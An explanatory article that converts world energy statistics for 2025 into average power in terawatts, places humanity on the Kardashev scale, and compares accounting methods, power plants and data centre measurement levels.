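# Measuring humanity's power use in terawatts and rating it on the Kardashev scale

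## Units of energy and power for a whole civilisation

In 2025 humanity used energy at an average rate of about 19 terawatts. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, and the watt is the unit on the label of a kettle or light bulb. The figure comes from the yearly total in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, which covers commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, so it leaves out most of the firewood and dung that households gather for themselves.

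A single number for the whole species allows comparison with smaller things, such as a person or a power station, and with much larger ones, such as the sunlight that reaches Earth or the entire output of the Sun. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev turned the second kind of comparison into a classification. He sorted technological civilisations into three types by the power they use:

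- Type I uses about as much power as humanity did in 1964, roughly 4 TW.
- Type II uses the whole output of its own star, roughly 4 × 10^26 watts (a 4 followed by 26 zeros).
- Type III uses power on the scale of its galaxy, roughly 4 × 10^37 watts.

Kardashev described Type I as a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" (quoted by the astronomer Ćirković, 2016). He gave its power as 4 × 10^19 ergs per second, which is 4 TW, since one watt is ten million ergs per second. Later authors raised the Type I figure, usually to 10^16 watts, or 10,000 TW.

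### Energy and power

Energy is the capacity to do work, and its unit is the joule. *Energy Primer* (Grubler, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2014), a textbook from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, defines one joule as the work done when a force of one newton acts over one metre. Power is the rate at which energy moves from one place or form to another, and its unit is the watt, which equals one joule per second.

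A kettle rated at 2,000 watts uses 2,000 joules of energy every second. If it takes three minutes to boil, it uses 360,000 joules. The energy used increases the longer the kettle runs, but its power rating stays the same.

Energy is related to power as distance is to speed. A driver who covers 8,760 kilometres in a year has averaged one kilometre per hour, because a year has 8,760 hours, even if the car stood in a garage for most of them. Similarly, dividing a year's energy use by the length of the year gives the average power. This average does not show peaks. An average of 19 TW is compatible with many patterns of use, and electricity demand in particular changes with the season, the time of day and even the minute.

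For 2025 the Energy Institute reports a world total of 600.31 exajoules (EJ). An exajoule is a billion billion joules, or 10^18. The conversion to terawatts takes three steps:

1. Write the total in joules: 600.31 EJ is 6.0031 × 10^20 joules.
2. Find the number of seconds in the year: 365 × 24 × 3,600 = 31,536,000.
3. Divide the first by the second: 1.904 × 10^13 joules per second, which is 19.04 TW.

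The length of the year slightly affects growth rates. Comparing the 2024 total of 592.18 EJ with the 2025 total gives growth of 1.4%, but the Energy Institute reports 1.7% because it corrects for the extra day in 2024, a leap year. Converting to average power makes the same correction, because it divides each total by the length of its year. The 2024 total over 366 days is 18.73 TW, and the rise from 18.73 to 19.04 TW is 1.7%.

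### Converting between the units

Energy statistics use several units, mostly for historical reasons. Electricity companies measure in watt-hours. A kilowatt-hour is the energy delivered by a thousand watts in an hour, or 3.6 million joules, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Oil statisticians use the tonne of oil equivalent (toe), which is fixed at 41.868 billion joules to represent the heat from burning a typical tonne of crude oil. World totals are in the billions of toe, so tables usually give them in millions (Mtoe). Some national statistics, including those of China and India, use the tonne of coal equivalent, which is 0.7 toe.

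| Quantity | EJ | TWh | Mtoe | Average power if spread over one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 EJ | 1 | 278 | 23.9 | 0.032 TW |
| 1,000 TWh | 3.6 | 1,000 | 86 | 0.114 TW |
| 1,000 Mtoe | 41.9 | 11,630 | 1,000 | 1.33 TW |
| 1 TW for a year | 31.5 | 8,760 | 753 | 1 TW |
| World supply, 2025 | 600.3 | 166,750 | 14,340 | 19.04 TW |

The last row can be used to check the earlier calculation. One exajoule is 277.8 TWh, so 600.31 EJ is about 166,750 TWh. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 19.04 TW, as before. Dividing a year's exajoules by 31.5 gives the approximate average power in terawatts.

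Terawatt-hours and terawatts are easy to confuse, since news reports often drop the word "hour". A terawatt-hour is a terawatt multiplied by an hour, which is an amount of energy. To convert it to average power, you need to know the period over which the energy was used. For example, 8,760 TWh is an average of 1 TW if used over a year, or about 12 TW if used over a month.

The mistake turns up in expert publications too. In its notes on method, the Energy Institute explains the TWh in its data-centre estimates as "terawatts per hour". That unit would measure how fast power is rising or falling, as when a grid operator brings on more generation each hour through the morning. The estimates themselves are amounts of energy, so only the wording is wrong. But a reader who treats yearly terawatt-hours as terawatts overstates the power by a factor of 8,760.

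### From coal to light

A total in joules also depends on where along the supply chain energy analysts measure it. They distinguish four stages, and the energy for a lamp that runs on electricity from coal passes through all of them.

*Primary energy* is the energy in the resource as it enters the human economy, here the chemical energy in the coal. The power station burns the coal, and the electricity that leaves the station is *secondary energy*. *Final energy* is what reaches the customer, here the electricity at the socket. *Useful energy* is what the customer's device produces in the form the customer wants, such as light from a lamp.

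The largest loss in absolute terms occurs at the power station. *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) puts the average efficiency of coal power stations at 32%, so 100 units of energy from coal yield 32 of electricity and 68 of heat, most of which escapes through chimneys and cooling systems. Power lines then lose some of the electricity as heat. This loss varies by country, and the table below assumes a round 10%. Grubler and colleagues calculate that with an incandescent bulb, only about 1% of the coal's energy ends up as light that somebody uses. Their figure accounts for the heat of the filament and the hours when the bulb lights an empty room.

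| Stage | Where it is in this chain | Units left | Lost before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Coal entering the power station | 100 | 68, as heat at the plant |
| Secondary | Electricity leaving the power station | 32 | About 3, as heat in the wires (assumed) |
| Final | Electricity at the socket | 29 | About 28, as heat in the bulb and light in empty rooms |
| Useful | Light that somebody uses | 1 | |

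Because energy is conserved, all 100 units still exist at the end, including those described as "lost". Nearly all of them have become low-temperature heat, which can do very little further work.

Changing the equipment anywhere in the chain changes the primary energy figure without changing the amount of light. Gas power stations average 45% efficiency, according to Ritchie and Rosado. If one of them supplied the same bulb, about 71 units of gas would replace the 100 units of coal, and recorded primary energy use would fall by 29%. Replacing the bulb with an LED would save much more.

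Grubler and colleagues found that in 2005 the world converted 496 EJ of primary energy into 330 EJ of final energy, and then into 169 EJ of useful energy. The first step was 67% efficient and the second 51%, so 34% of the primary energy became useful energy. The efficiency of the second step varied greatly by use. Road vehicles turned 66.9 EJ of fuel into 13.7 EJ of motion, about a fifth, while iron and steel works got 11.5 EJ of useful energy from 14.4 EJ, about four fifths.

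The overall proportion seems to have changed little since. *Reframing energy for the age of electricity* (2026) estimates useful energy in 2023 at 209 EJ, again about a third of primary energy. This figure is not fully comparable with the older one because it excludes 42 EJ of fuel that became plastics and other products, while the older estimate counts such feedstocks as useful energy. Ember, an energy think tank, also writes in its foreword to the Energy Institute's review that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat.

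The 19 TW figure measures primary power. Useful power is much smaller, at 6.6 TW (209 EJ over a year). It is arguably a better measure of what a civilisation gets done, but it depends on estimated efficiencies for millions of engines, boilers and lamps. Ritchie and Rosado also note that no open international dataset covers final or useful energy. World comparisons therefore nearly always use primary energy, although that total also depends on a convention for counting electricity generated without combustion.

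### A ladder of powers

The powers in these comparisons run from a human body to a star. The right-hand column of the next table gives each one's logarithm.

| Source or user | Power | In watts | Base-ten logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person at rest | 100 W | 10^2 | 2.0 |
| World energy supply per person, 2025 | 2.3 kW | 2.3 × 10^3 | 3.4 |
| A large nuclear reactor, as electricity | About 1 GW | 10^9 | 9.0 |
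| All humanity, 2025 | 19 TW | 1.9 × 10^13 | 13.3 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts (insolation) | 170,000 TW | 1.7 × 10^17 | 17.2 |
| The Sun | 380 trillion TW | 3.8 × 10^26 | 26.6 |

The per-person figure comes from the Energy Institute's world average of 72.93 billion joules a year. Dividing that by the number of seconds in a year gives about 2,300 watts, or 23 times what a resting body gives off. The same calculation gives 8,600 watts for the United States, 850 watts for India and 140 watts for eastern Africa, where much of the cooking fuel is never sold and so isn't counted.

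The reactor's entry is its electrical output, which is secondary energy. Nuclear plants turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so the figure for primary energy would be near 3 GW.

On an ordinary chart with the Sun at the top, every other row would look like zero. Logarithms solve this by counting factors of ten. The base-ten logarithm of a number, written log10, is the exponent to which ten must be raised to give that number. A hundred is 10 × 10, or 10^2, so its logarithm is 2, and a billion is 10^9, so its logarithm is 9. A number between two powers of ten has a logarithm between their exponents. For example, 2 is about 10^0.30, so log10 of 2 is about 0.30 and log10 of 200 is about 2.30.

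You can find the logarithm of a large number by hand by writing it as a small number times a power of ten, then adding the small number's logarithm to the exponent, because multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. Humanity uses 19 TW, or 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of 1.9 is 0.28, so the logarithm of the total is 13.28. Dividing two numbers subtracts their logarithms. The power of the sunlight Earth intercepts, in watts, has a logarithm of 17.23, which is 3.95 more than humanity's. Since 10^3.95 is about 8,900, Earth intercepts about 8,900 times as much power in sunlight as humanity uses.

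Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios, so each whole step multiplies power by ten. Going from 13.3 to 14.3 would take humanity from 19 TW to 190 TW, an increase of 171 TW, and the next step would add 1,710 TW. Humanity is only one step below 14.3, the logarithmic midpoint between a resting person and the Sun, even though its power use equals about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output.

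The decimal form of Kardashev's scale uses the logarithm of a civilisation's power, so small errors in the total have little effect on the rating. A figure that is 10% too high raises the logarithm by only 0.04. Counting useful energy instead of primary energy lowers the logarithm by about 0.5. Confusing terawatt-hours with terawatts raises it by 3.9. For 2025, this mistake gives 166,750 TW, which can look meaningful because it is, by coincidence, only about 4% below the total power of the sunlight that Earth intercepts.

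## Estimating the world's power use from energy statistics

The 19 TW figure is a sum of fuels and electricity, and a reader can reproduce it from published tables in six steps:

1. Choose the boundary, meaning which kinds of energy the total will include.
2. Collect the year's quantities: tonnes of coal, barrels of oil, cubic metres of gas, and terawatt-hours from power plants that burn no fossil fuel.
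3. Multiply each fuel by its heating value, the energy that one tonne, barrel or cubic metre gives off when it burns.
4. Choose a rule for turning non-fossil electricity into primary energy.
5. Add the results.
6. Divide by the number of seconds in the year.

Estimating the world's power use from energy statistics is mostly arithmetic, but statisticians must choose what energy to include and how to count electricity. Different choices can produce totals for the same year that differ by 2 TW or more.

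### From barrels and tonnes to exajoules

The Energy Institute reports that the world consumed about 103 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, or 37.6 billion barrels over the year. In its conversion tables, a tonne of average oil products equals 8.058 barrels and contains 43.076 billion joules. The year's consumption was therefore 4.67 billion tonnes, containing 201 EJ, compared with a published figure of 200.97 EJ. The match is partly luck, since a difference of half a million barrels a day would change the result by 1 EJ.

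The same calculation works for gas. In 2025 the United States produced 1,074 billion cubic metres, about 160 billion more than it used, so it used about 914 billion. At 36 million joules per cubic metre, that comes to 32.9 EJ, close to the 32.88 EJ in the Energy Institute's table.

Converting coal tonnages to energy takes more care because the energy per tonne varies so much. One exajoule takes about 40 million tonnes of hard coal, but 95 million tonnes of lignite and similar soft coals. Applying a single heating value to the total tonnage will therefore give a wrong answer for a country that burns a lot of lignite.

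The sum lists only nuclear and renewable electricity separately, because it already includes the fuel burned in coal, gas and oil power stations. Those stations generated 18,264 TWh (66 EJ) in 2025, so adding all electricity to all fuel would count that energy twice and overstate world power by 2.1 TW.

The Energy Institute's entries for 2025 are as follows.

| Source | Energy in 2025 (EJ) | Average power (TW) | Share |
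|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 200.97 | 6.37 | 33.5% |
| Coal | 166.03 | 5.26 | 27.7% |
| Natural gas | 150.70 | 4.78 | 25.1% |
| Nuclear | 31.04 | 0.98 | 5.2% |
| Hydro | 16.12 | 0.51 | 2.7% |
| Other renewables | 35.45 | 1.12 | 5.9% |
| Total | 600.31 | 19.04 | 100% |

Fossil fuels supply 517.7 EJ of this, or 16.4 TW. The line for other renewables combines 30.35 EJ for power from wind, sunlight, biomass and underground heat with 5.10 EJ of liquid biofuels such as ethanol.

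### Three rules for electricity made without fossil fuel

The energy going into a coal power station is easy to work out from the tonnes of fuel it buys. Wind and solar farms buy no fuel, and energy statistics leave out both the kinetic energy of the air passing through the turbines and the sunlight reaching the panels, which carries several times more energy than the panels turn into electricity. Compilers therefore need a convention for giving each terawatt-hour of wind or solar electricity a primary energy value, and three are in common use.

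- Under the *physical energy content method*, energy enters the statistics at the first point where it has several practical uses. That is how the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy data, explains the rule in the IEA's *Understanding and using the Energy Balance* (2017). For wind, hydro and solar panels that point is the electricity, so the conversion factor is 100%. For nuclear and geothermal plants it is the heat, which could warm buildings as well as drive a turbine.
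- Under the *substitution method*, compilers divide non-fossil electricity by the efficiency of a typical fossil-fuelled plant. Ritchie and Rosado give this as about 38% to 41%. The result is the fuel that such a plant would have burned to generate the same electricity.
- Under the *direct equivalent method*, all non-combustible electricity counts as the electricity produced, including nuclear and geothermal. Biomass still counts as fuel, because power stations burn it.

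Heat flows inside power plants are hard to measure, so the heat figures in the physical energy content method are estimates. The Energy Institute divides nuclear electricity by 33% and geothermal electricity by 10%. It also uses 33% for biomass power and for concentrating solar plants, which use mirrors to produce heat. Nuclear plants generated 2,845.4 TWh (10.24 EJ) of electricity in 2025, and dividing this by 0.33 gives the 31.04 EJ in the table.

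The same 100 TWh of electricity can therefore add very different amounts to the world total.

| Source of 100 TWh of electricity | Physical energy content | Substitution at 40% | Direct equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, hydro or solar panels | 100 TWh | 250 TWh | 100 TWh |
| Nuclear | 303 TWh | 250 TWh | 100 TWh |
| Geothermal | 1,000 TWh | 250 TWh | 100 TWh |

Recomputing the 2025 total under each rule requires separating geothermal from biomass power, which the Energy Institute's printed tables combine into a single figure of 744.9 TWh. If all of that came from biomass, it would count as 8.1 EJ, but the published total for renewable power implies about 10.5 EJ for the combined category. Roughly 90 TWh of geothermal electricity, entered at ten times its output, accounts for the difference.

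| 2025, in EJ | Physical energy content | Direct equivalent | Substitution at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, coal and gas | 517.7 | 517.7 | 517.7 |
| Nuclear | 31.0 | 10.2 | 25.6 |
| Hydro | 16.1 | 16.1 | 40.3 |
| Wind and solar | 19.9 | 19.9 | 49.7 |
| Biomass and geothermal power | 10.5 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Liquid biofuels | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 600.3 | 576.5 | 646.4 |
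| Average power | 19.0 TW | 18.3 TW | 20.5 TW |
| Fossil share | 86% | 90% | 80% |

The substitution total is 20.4 TW if the assumed efficiency is 41% and 20.7 TW if it is 38%. The IEA once used 36%, which would give about 21 TW.

The choice of accounting method changes the shares of different energy sources more than it changes the total. Hydro plants generated over 50% more electricity than nuclear plants in 2025, yet the physical energy content method counts nuclear as almost twice as large as hydro. Wind and solar together make up 3.3% of the total by that method and 7.7% by the substitution method.

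Growth rates also depend on the accounting method. With a constant 40% efficiency, the substitution method gives 20.0 TW for 2024 and 20.5 TW for 2025, a rise of 2.3%, compared with 1.7% under the physical energy content method. The gap between the two totals widens as wind and solar expand.

### Why the main databases changed their rule

The Energy Institute used substitution until 2024. Its *Statistical Review of World Energy 2025* (2025) switched to physical energy content, calling the old measure "arbitrary" and objecting that it included conversion losses that did not exist. The institute also wanted to match the United Nations' recommendations for energy statistics, which the UN's statistical commission adopted in 2011. The IEA had already stopped using substitution for hydro, wind and solar power for much the same reasons.

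Our World in Data, a website whose energy charts rely on Energy Institute data, followed in August 2026. Ritchie and Rosado explain that the change covers the whole historical series and affects almost all of the site's primary energy charts. A chart downloaded in September 2026 can therefore show different values for every year than the same chart saved in July, even though the energy actually used in those years is the same.

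Ritchie and Rosado write that the Energy Institute no longer publishes primary energy data by the substitution method, but the Institute states in its 2026 edition that the old measure will stay available online. It is therefore unclear how easy the old series will be to find. Both versions may be labelled "primary energy", so it helps to check which method a downloaded file uses.

#### Substitution

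A unit of electricity can do work that would take two or three units of energy from coal, so counting them equally understates the importance of wind and solar. Substitution corrects for this by dividing wind and solar output by a power station's efficiency, which makes it comparable with energy from coal.

Evans and Nam (2026) criticise the new figures on these grounds in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. They describe a "primary energy fallacy", the belief that clean sources must replace every joule of fossil fuel, including those lost as heat. In one diagram they discuss, 105 units of energy go into transport and only 20 come out as movement. Electric transport would not need to replace the other 85.

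The objection is valid as a warning about shares. Replacing 100 EJ of coal burned in power stations that are 32% efficient takes 32 EJ of wind electricity, but a reader who looks only at primary energy could expect to need about three times as many turbines.

It is a weaker reason for using substitution to measure the world total. In a world that ran entirely on 100 EJ of solar electricity, the substitution method would give 250 EJ, of which 150 EJ would be heat from fuel that nobody burned. There would also be no fossil-fuelled plants left to average when calculating the conversion factor.

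#### Physical energy content

This method doesn't count fuel that was never burned, and it records the gain in efficiency when an economy switches to electricity from wind or sunlight. Evans and Nam quote the Energy Institute's expectation that "primary energy demand will decrease" as this happens.

A falling total can therefore reflect better equipment, with no loss of heat, light or transport, or merely a change in the mix of power plants. If a country replaced reactors that produced 100 TWh a year with wind farms of the same output, its recorded energy supply would drop by about 200 TWh, although its customers would receive the same amount of electricity.

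The geothermal factor can greatly distort comparisons between countries. Iceland has the highest energy supply per person in the Energy Institute's tables, at 745 billion joules, ahead of Qatar. Geothermal plants produced 5.6 of its 18.8 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 30%. At a factor of 10%, that electricity makes up about two-thirds of the country's energy supply. Under the direct equivalent method, Iceland would have about 300 billion joules per person, close to Canada's figure.

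Even though this method counts each unit of solar electricity only once, solar power was the largest contributor to the growth of world energy supply in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). In the Energy Institute's data, solar generation rose by 644 TWh, or 2.3 EJ, while gas grew by 2.0 EJ. The substitution method would put the rise in solar at 5.8 EJ, more than the growth of oil, gas and coal combined.

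#### Direct equivalent

This method is appealing because it needs no assumed efficiency for nuclear or geothermal plants and gives equal entries to a reactor and a wind farm with equal output. Modellers often use it in long-range climate scenarios. Its drawback is that it leaves out the heat reactors release beyond the electricity they generate, which came to about 21 EJ in 2025, or 0.7 TW.

Physical energy content seems the best of the three methods for estimating the power a civilisation releases, because it includes the reactors' heat and leaves out fuel that nobody burned. Electricity generation or final energy is a better guide than any version of primary energy for comparing what different sources contribute. The IEA makes a similar recommendation, since the choice of method affects neither measure.

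### What falls inside the boundary

The IEA's world total for 2025 is 655 EJ, up 1.3% on the year before, according to its *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), as cited in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). That is an average of 20.8 TW, 1.7 TW more than the Energy Institute's total.

Both organisations use the physical energy content method, so the difference must come mainly from which energy sources they count. The Energy Institute's line for other renewables covers only electricity and liquid biofuels and leaves out wood burned directly for heat. The IEA includes traditional biomass, which has its own category in a chart of world demand in its *Context and scenario design*. It also counts the wood and waste that factories and heating plants burn.

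Firewood and dung make up only part of the 55 EJ gap. Another part is this industrial biomass, and some probably comes from heating values, because the IEA uses national values where it can and the Energy Institute converts gas with a standard one. The amount of firewood is also uncertain, because no meter or invoice records the wood that households gather themselves, and statisticians have to estimate it from surveys.

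Humanity uses about 19 TW if only traded energy is counted, or about 21 TW if biomass burned for heat is included. The wider boundary better describes all of humanity, since cooking over wood uses energy just as cooking over gas does. The narrower one has more reliable data and suits year-to-year comparisons. Either total should be given with its boundary.

A total can also leave out the fuel used by ships and aircraft on international routes. The Energy Institute includes this fuel in national oil consumption, which is one reason its figure for Singapore, a major refuelling port, is 628 billion joules per person. The IEA lists the fuel separately as "international bunkers", so the sum of its country figures excludes it.

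#### What neither total includes

Energy statistics include a source only once it becomes a product that someone could sell as energy. The IEA, for example, counts biogas but not the manure or landfill waste it came from. The statistics therefore leave out several energy flows that people depend on.

- Food is the easiest to estimate. The Energy Institute's total and its average per person imply a population of 8.2 billion. At the 100 watts that a resting body gives off, they need about 0.8 TW of food. Active people need more, and the estimate excludes food that goes to waste.
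- Animal feed would add a further amount. It matters most in comparisons with earlier centuries, when oxen and horses did much of the work.
- Daylight replaces lamps for much of the day, but only the lamps appear in the statistics.
- Passive heat is the warmth that sunlight brings into buildings. Two square metres of window in full sun can admit more than a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. The heater's electricity counts and the sunlight does not.

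Energy statistics don't count the energy from the sun and wind that dries clothes on a washing line, so a household that replaces its line with an electric dryer raises the world's recorded energy use.

The Energy Institute's gas figures also exclude flared gas, which oil producers burn at the well because they have no way to sell it. The Institute estimates that flaring produces around 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. With its emission factor for gas, that implies 6 or 7 EJ a year, or about 0.2 TW of unused heat.

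### Heating values and raw materials

Most fuels contain hydrogen, which turns into water vapour when they burn. If the vapour condenses, it releases heat. The *gross* heating value includes this heat and the *net* value leaves it out. The Energy Institute and the IEA report net values.

The difference is large for natural gas, which yields 40 million joules per cubic metre gross and 36 million net. Using the gross value would raise the world's gas consumption from 150.7 to 167.4 EJ. For oil and coal the gross value is typically about 5% higher, which would add another 18 EJ. Together these changes would raise the 2025 total to about 635 EJ, or 20.1 TW, for the same amount of fuel burned. It is easy to mix the two conventions by mistake with gas, because the Energy Institute uses the gross value to standardise volumes and the net value to calculate energy.

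Chemical plants turn some oil and gas into plastics and fertiliser instead of burning it, and road builders use bitumen. The world totals include this material at its full heating value. Subtracting the 42 EJ that *Reframing energy for the age of electricity* attributes to these uses in 2023 would cut the 2025 total to 558 EJ, or 17.7 TW.

An estimate of how much oil and gas the economy needs should include the oil and gas made into plastic, but an estimate of how much heat humanity releases should leave them out, at least until someone burns the plastic as waste.

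### The range of defensible totals

The next table shows how much each choice would change the Energy Institute's figure if everything else stayed the same.

| Choice | EJ in 2025 | TW |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out fuels used as raw materials | 558 | 17.7 |
| Direct equivalent method | 577 | 18.3 |
| Energy Institute's published total | 600 | 19.0 |
| Add food, at resting needs | 626 | 19.9 |
| Gross heating values | 635 | 20.1 |
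| Substitution method at 40% | 646 | 20.5 |
| IEA boundary | 655 | 20.8 |

Combining the IEA's boundary with the substitution method gives about 701 EJ, or 22.2 TW. A range of 18 to 22 TW therefore covers the usual conventions. Nearly all of this spread comes from definitions, so better measurements would do little to narrow it. Across the whole range, the Kardashev rating changes by less than 0.01.

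Growth rates can be precise even when estimates of the total vary this widely. If a compiler uses the same boundary, heating values and method each year, most of their effect cancels out when one year is compared with another. The 1.7% rise in 2025 is therefore meaningful, even though the choice of definitions could shift either year's total by more than 1 TW.

### Errors that show up in the numbers

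Many mistakes in published totals are easy to spot, because they produce changes that the real energy system could not have made.

Comparing the Energy Institute's 592 EJ for 2024 with the IEA's 655 EJ for 2025 suggests that energy use rose by 11% in a year. Both sources show growth below 2%, so a rise of that size almost certainly comes from the change of source.

Figures from a single organisation can also conflict, and these conflicts are harder to notice. The chart in the IEA's *Context and scenario design* shows 654 EJ for 2024. Comparing that with the IEA's 655 EJ for 2025 suggests growth of 0.2%, but the IEA reports 1.3%, which implies a 2024 total of about 647 EJ. The two publications evidently use different data or definitions. Taking both years from the same edition avoids the problem.

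A sudden change in the share of renewables can come from a change in accounting method. By the physical energy content method, renewables including hydro supplied 8.2% of the world's energy in 2024 and 8.6% in 2025. By the substitution method, the 2025 share is 15.9%. A chart that switches from the first method to the second between those years shows the share nearly doubling, although renewable electricity output grew by 9%.

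A switch in the other direction makes the total fall. If the total is 20.0 TW by substitution in 2024 and 19.0 TW by physical energy content in 2025, power use appears to drop by 5%. The total fell by about 4.5% in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy, so a steeper drop in a year without a crisis suggests a change of method. Electricity generation in terawatt-hours is a useful check because it is the same under all three methods.

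Grubler and colleagues found that final energy was 67% of primary energy in 2005. If that ratio still roughly holds, final energy in 2025 was between 12 and 14 TW, depending on the boundary. A recent world total in that range is probably final energy reported as primary, which excludes the losses in power stations and refineries.

The share given for electricity can reveal the same mistake. Electricity generation equals about 19% of total energy supply, according to the Energy Institute, while Evans and Nam put electricity at around 22% of final energy. An article that combines the 22% share with a total of 600 EJ has mixed final energy with total supply. A figure near 3.7 TW instead counts only the world's electricity generation, 32,202 TWh averaged over the year.

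## Comparing power stations and data centres with the world total

A large nuclear reactor has a rated capacity of about 1 GW, and humanity uses about 19 TW, or 19,000 GW. It is tempting to conclude that 19,000 reactors could power the world. But the reactor's figure is the most electricity it can produce at any moment, while the world figure is a yearly average that consists mostly of fuel. A fair comparison needs three corrections:

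1. Convert rated capacity to average output, because no plant runs at full power all year.
2. Convert electricity to primary energy if the plant makes its electricity from heat.
3. Divide by a world total of the same kind, which means world electricity for a plant's electricity and total energy supply for its primary energy.

### A one-gigawatt reactor

The first correction uses the *capacity factor*. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports* defines this as the energy a plant produces in a year divided by what it would produce at rated power all year. A 1 GW reactor with a capacity factor of 90% averages 0.9 GW and produces 7.9 TWh a year.

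The second correction is needed because a reactor's quoted capacity is normally electrical. Global Energy Monitor's *Nuclear capacity definitions* explains that thermal capacity, which is measured in thermal megawatts, is the heat that passes from the fuel to the coolant. The Energy Institute assumes 33% efficiency, so 0.9 GW of electricity counts as 2.7 GW of primary energy.

The third correction concerns which world total to use. The world consumed 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.3 TW, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

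| Comparison | Calculation | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Primary energy with primary energy | 19.04 TW ÷ 2.73 GW | 7,000 |
| Electricity with electricity | 3.26 TW ÷ 0.9 GW | 3,600 |
| Primary energy with electricity (mismatched) | 19.04 TW ÷ 0.9 GW | 21,000 |

About 7,000 reactors would release as much primary energy as the world now uses, and about 3,600 would generate as much electricity as it consumes. Both comparisons are correct. The figure of 21,000 comes from dividing the world's primary energy use by the electrical output of one reactor. This treats a joule of coal or petrol as if it did as much work as a joule of electricity, although most of the fuel's energy escapes as heat.

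A capacity factor of 90% is somewhat generous. Reactors that generated electricity in 2025 averaged 83.7%, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. The association also reports 2,702 TWh of output from about 400 GW of operable capacity, which works out at 77% when idle reactors are included. At 83.7%, the two answers rise to 7,500 and 3,900 reactors. At either 90% or 83.7%, matching the world's electricity would take roughly nine or ten times today's nuclear capacity.

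### World electricity as an average power

The Energy Institute's figure for world electricity in 2025 is higher than the IEA's, at 32,202 TWh or 3.7 TW. It measures gross generation, which includes the electricity that power stations use to run their own pumps and fans and that the grid loses on the way to customers. These probably explain most of the 11% gap. Gross generation is the better total to compare with a power station's output, while consumption is better for a user such as a data centre. Matching the world's gross generation would take 4,100 of the reactors in the example.

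The same gap can affect claims about a single country. The Barakah nuclear plant provides 25% of the United Arab Emirates' electricity needs, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant completes first year of full fleet operations*. The Energy Institute puts the country's nuclear output at 39.1 TWh in 2025 and its gross generation at 184.4 TWh, a nuclear share of 21%. Both percentages could be right if the first is a share of consumption.

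The primary energy used to generate the world's electricity can be estimated by dividing the output of fossil-fuel power stations by their efficiency. Ritchie and Rosado give average efficiencies of 32% for coal and 45% for gas, and this estimate assumes 35% for oil. Adding nuclear and renewable power as the Energy Institute counts them brings the total to about 260 EJ a year, or 8.3 TW. Power stations therefore take in about 43% of the world's energy supply and turn it into 3.7 TW of electricity, of which 3.3 TW reaches users. On average, each unit of electricity used takes about 2.5 units of primary energy.

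The IEA expects consumption to reach 30,700 TWh in 2027. That would raise the average by 0.24 TW in two years, equal to the output of about 270 one-gigawatt reactors at a 90% capacity factor.

### Dams, reactors, solar parks and wind farms

The next table applies the corrections to four kinds of plant. The Three Gorges dam's turbines have a combined rating of 22.5 GW, and its operator, China Yangtze Power, reported an output of 95.7 TWh in its *Announcement on Electricity Generation in 2025* (2026). Barakah's four reactors have a total capacity of 5.6 GW, according to Inspenet's *Barakah consolidates 25% of UAE electricity with IAEA backing*. The solar park and the offshore wind farm are illustrative examples, each with a capacity of 1 GW, and their capacity factors are assumed values for a sunny site and a windy site.

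| Plant | Rated capacity | Yearly output | Capacity factor | Average output | Share of world electricity generation | Share of world energy supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gorges dam, 2025 | 22.5 GW | 95.7 TWh | 49% | 10.9 GW | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| Barakah nuclear plant, 2025 | 5.6 GW | 39.1 TWh | 80% | 4.5 GW | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| Solar park (illustration) | 1 GW | 1.8 TWh | 20% | 0.2 GW | 0.005% | 0.001% |
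| Offshore wind farm (illustration) | 1 GW | 3.9 TWh | 45% | 0.45 GW | 0.012% | 0.002% |

Three Gorges has four times the rated capacity of Barakah but only about two and a half times the output, because the river can't keep all the turbines at full power throughout the year. Barakah is higher in the last column because the statistics count the heat from its reactors, about 13.5 GW, but only the electricity from the dam.

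A single year's capacity factor can also mislead, especially for a dam. China Yangtze Power reports that output at Three Gorges rose 15% in 2025, which implies a capacity factor of about 42% in 2024. Yet 4% less water flowed into the reservoir in 2025 than in 2024. The increase came largely in the last quarter, when output was 79% higher than a year earlier. A dam can produce more electricity from less water if less of it spills past the turbines or if the reservoir stands higher.

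Solar power has the largest gap between capacity and output. The Energy Institute reports that the world installed a record 511 GW of solar capacity in 2025, more than the total capacity of the world's nuclear reactors. Solar output rose by about 650 TWh that year, an average of 74 GW, while the reactors averaged over 300 GW. Dividing 74 GW by 511 GW gives a capacity factor of about 15%. This is a rough estimate, because part of the rise came from panels installed in 2024, and panels installed late in 2025 had little time to contribute. A well-placed solar park should do better than the world average, which includes rooftop panels in cloudy northern regions.

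Comparisons with cities need the same care with units. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says Barakah has generated more than 120 TWh since its first unit started, which it equates to New York City's annual demand. But the city's demand peaks at 11 GW, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Even if demand stayed at that peak all year, the city would use only about 96 TWh, so its actual annual demand must be well below 120 TWh.

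### Measuring an AI data centre

Epoch AI distinguishes four levels at which a data centre's power can be measured, each of which includes the one before: the AI chips, the servers that hold them, all the computing equipment, and the whole site. Epoch ranks data centres by the third level, called *IT power*.

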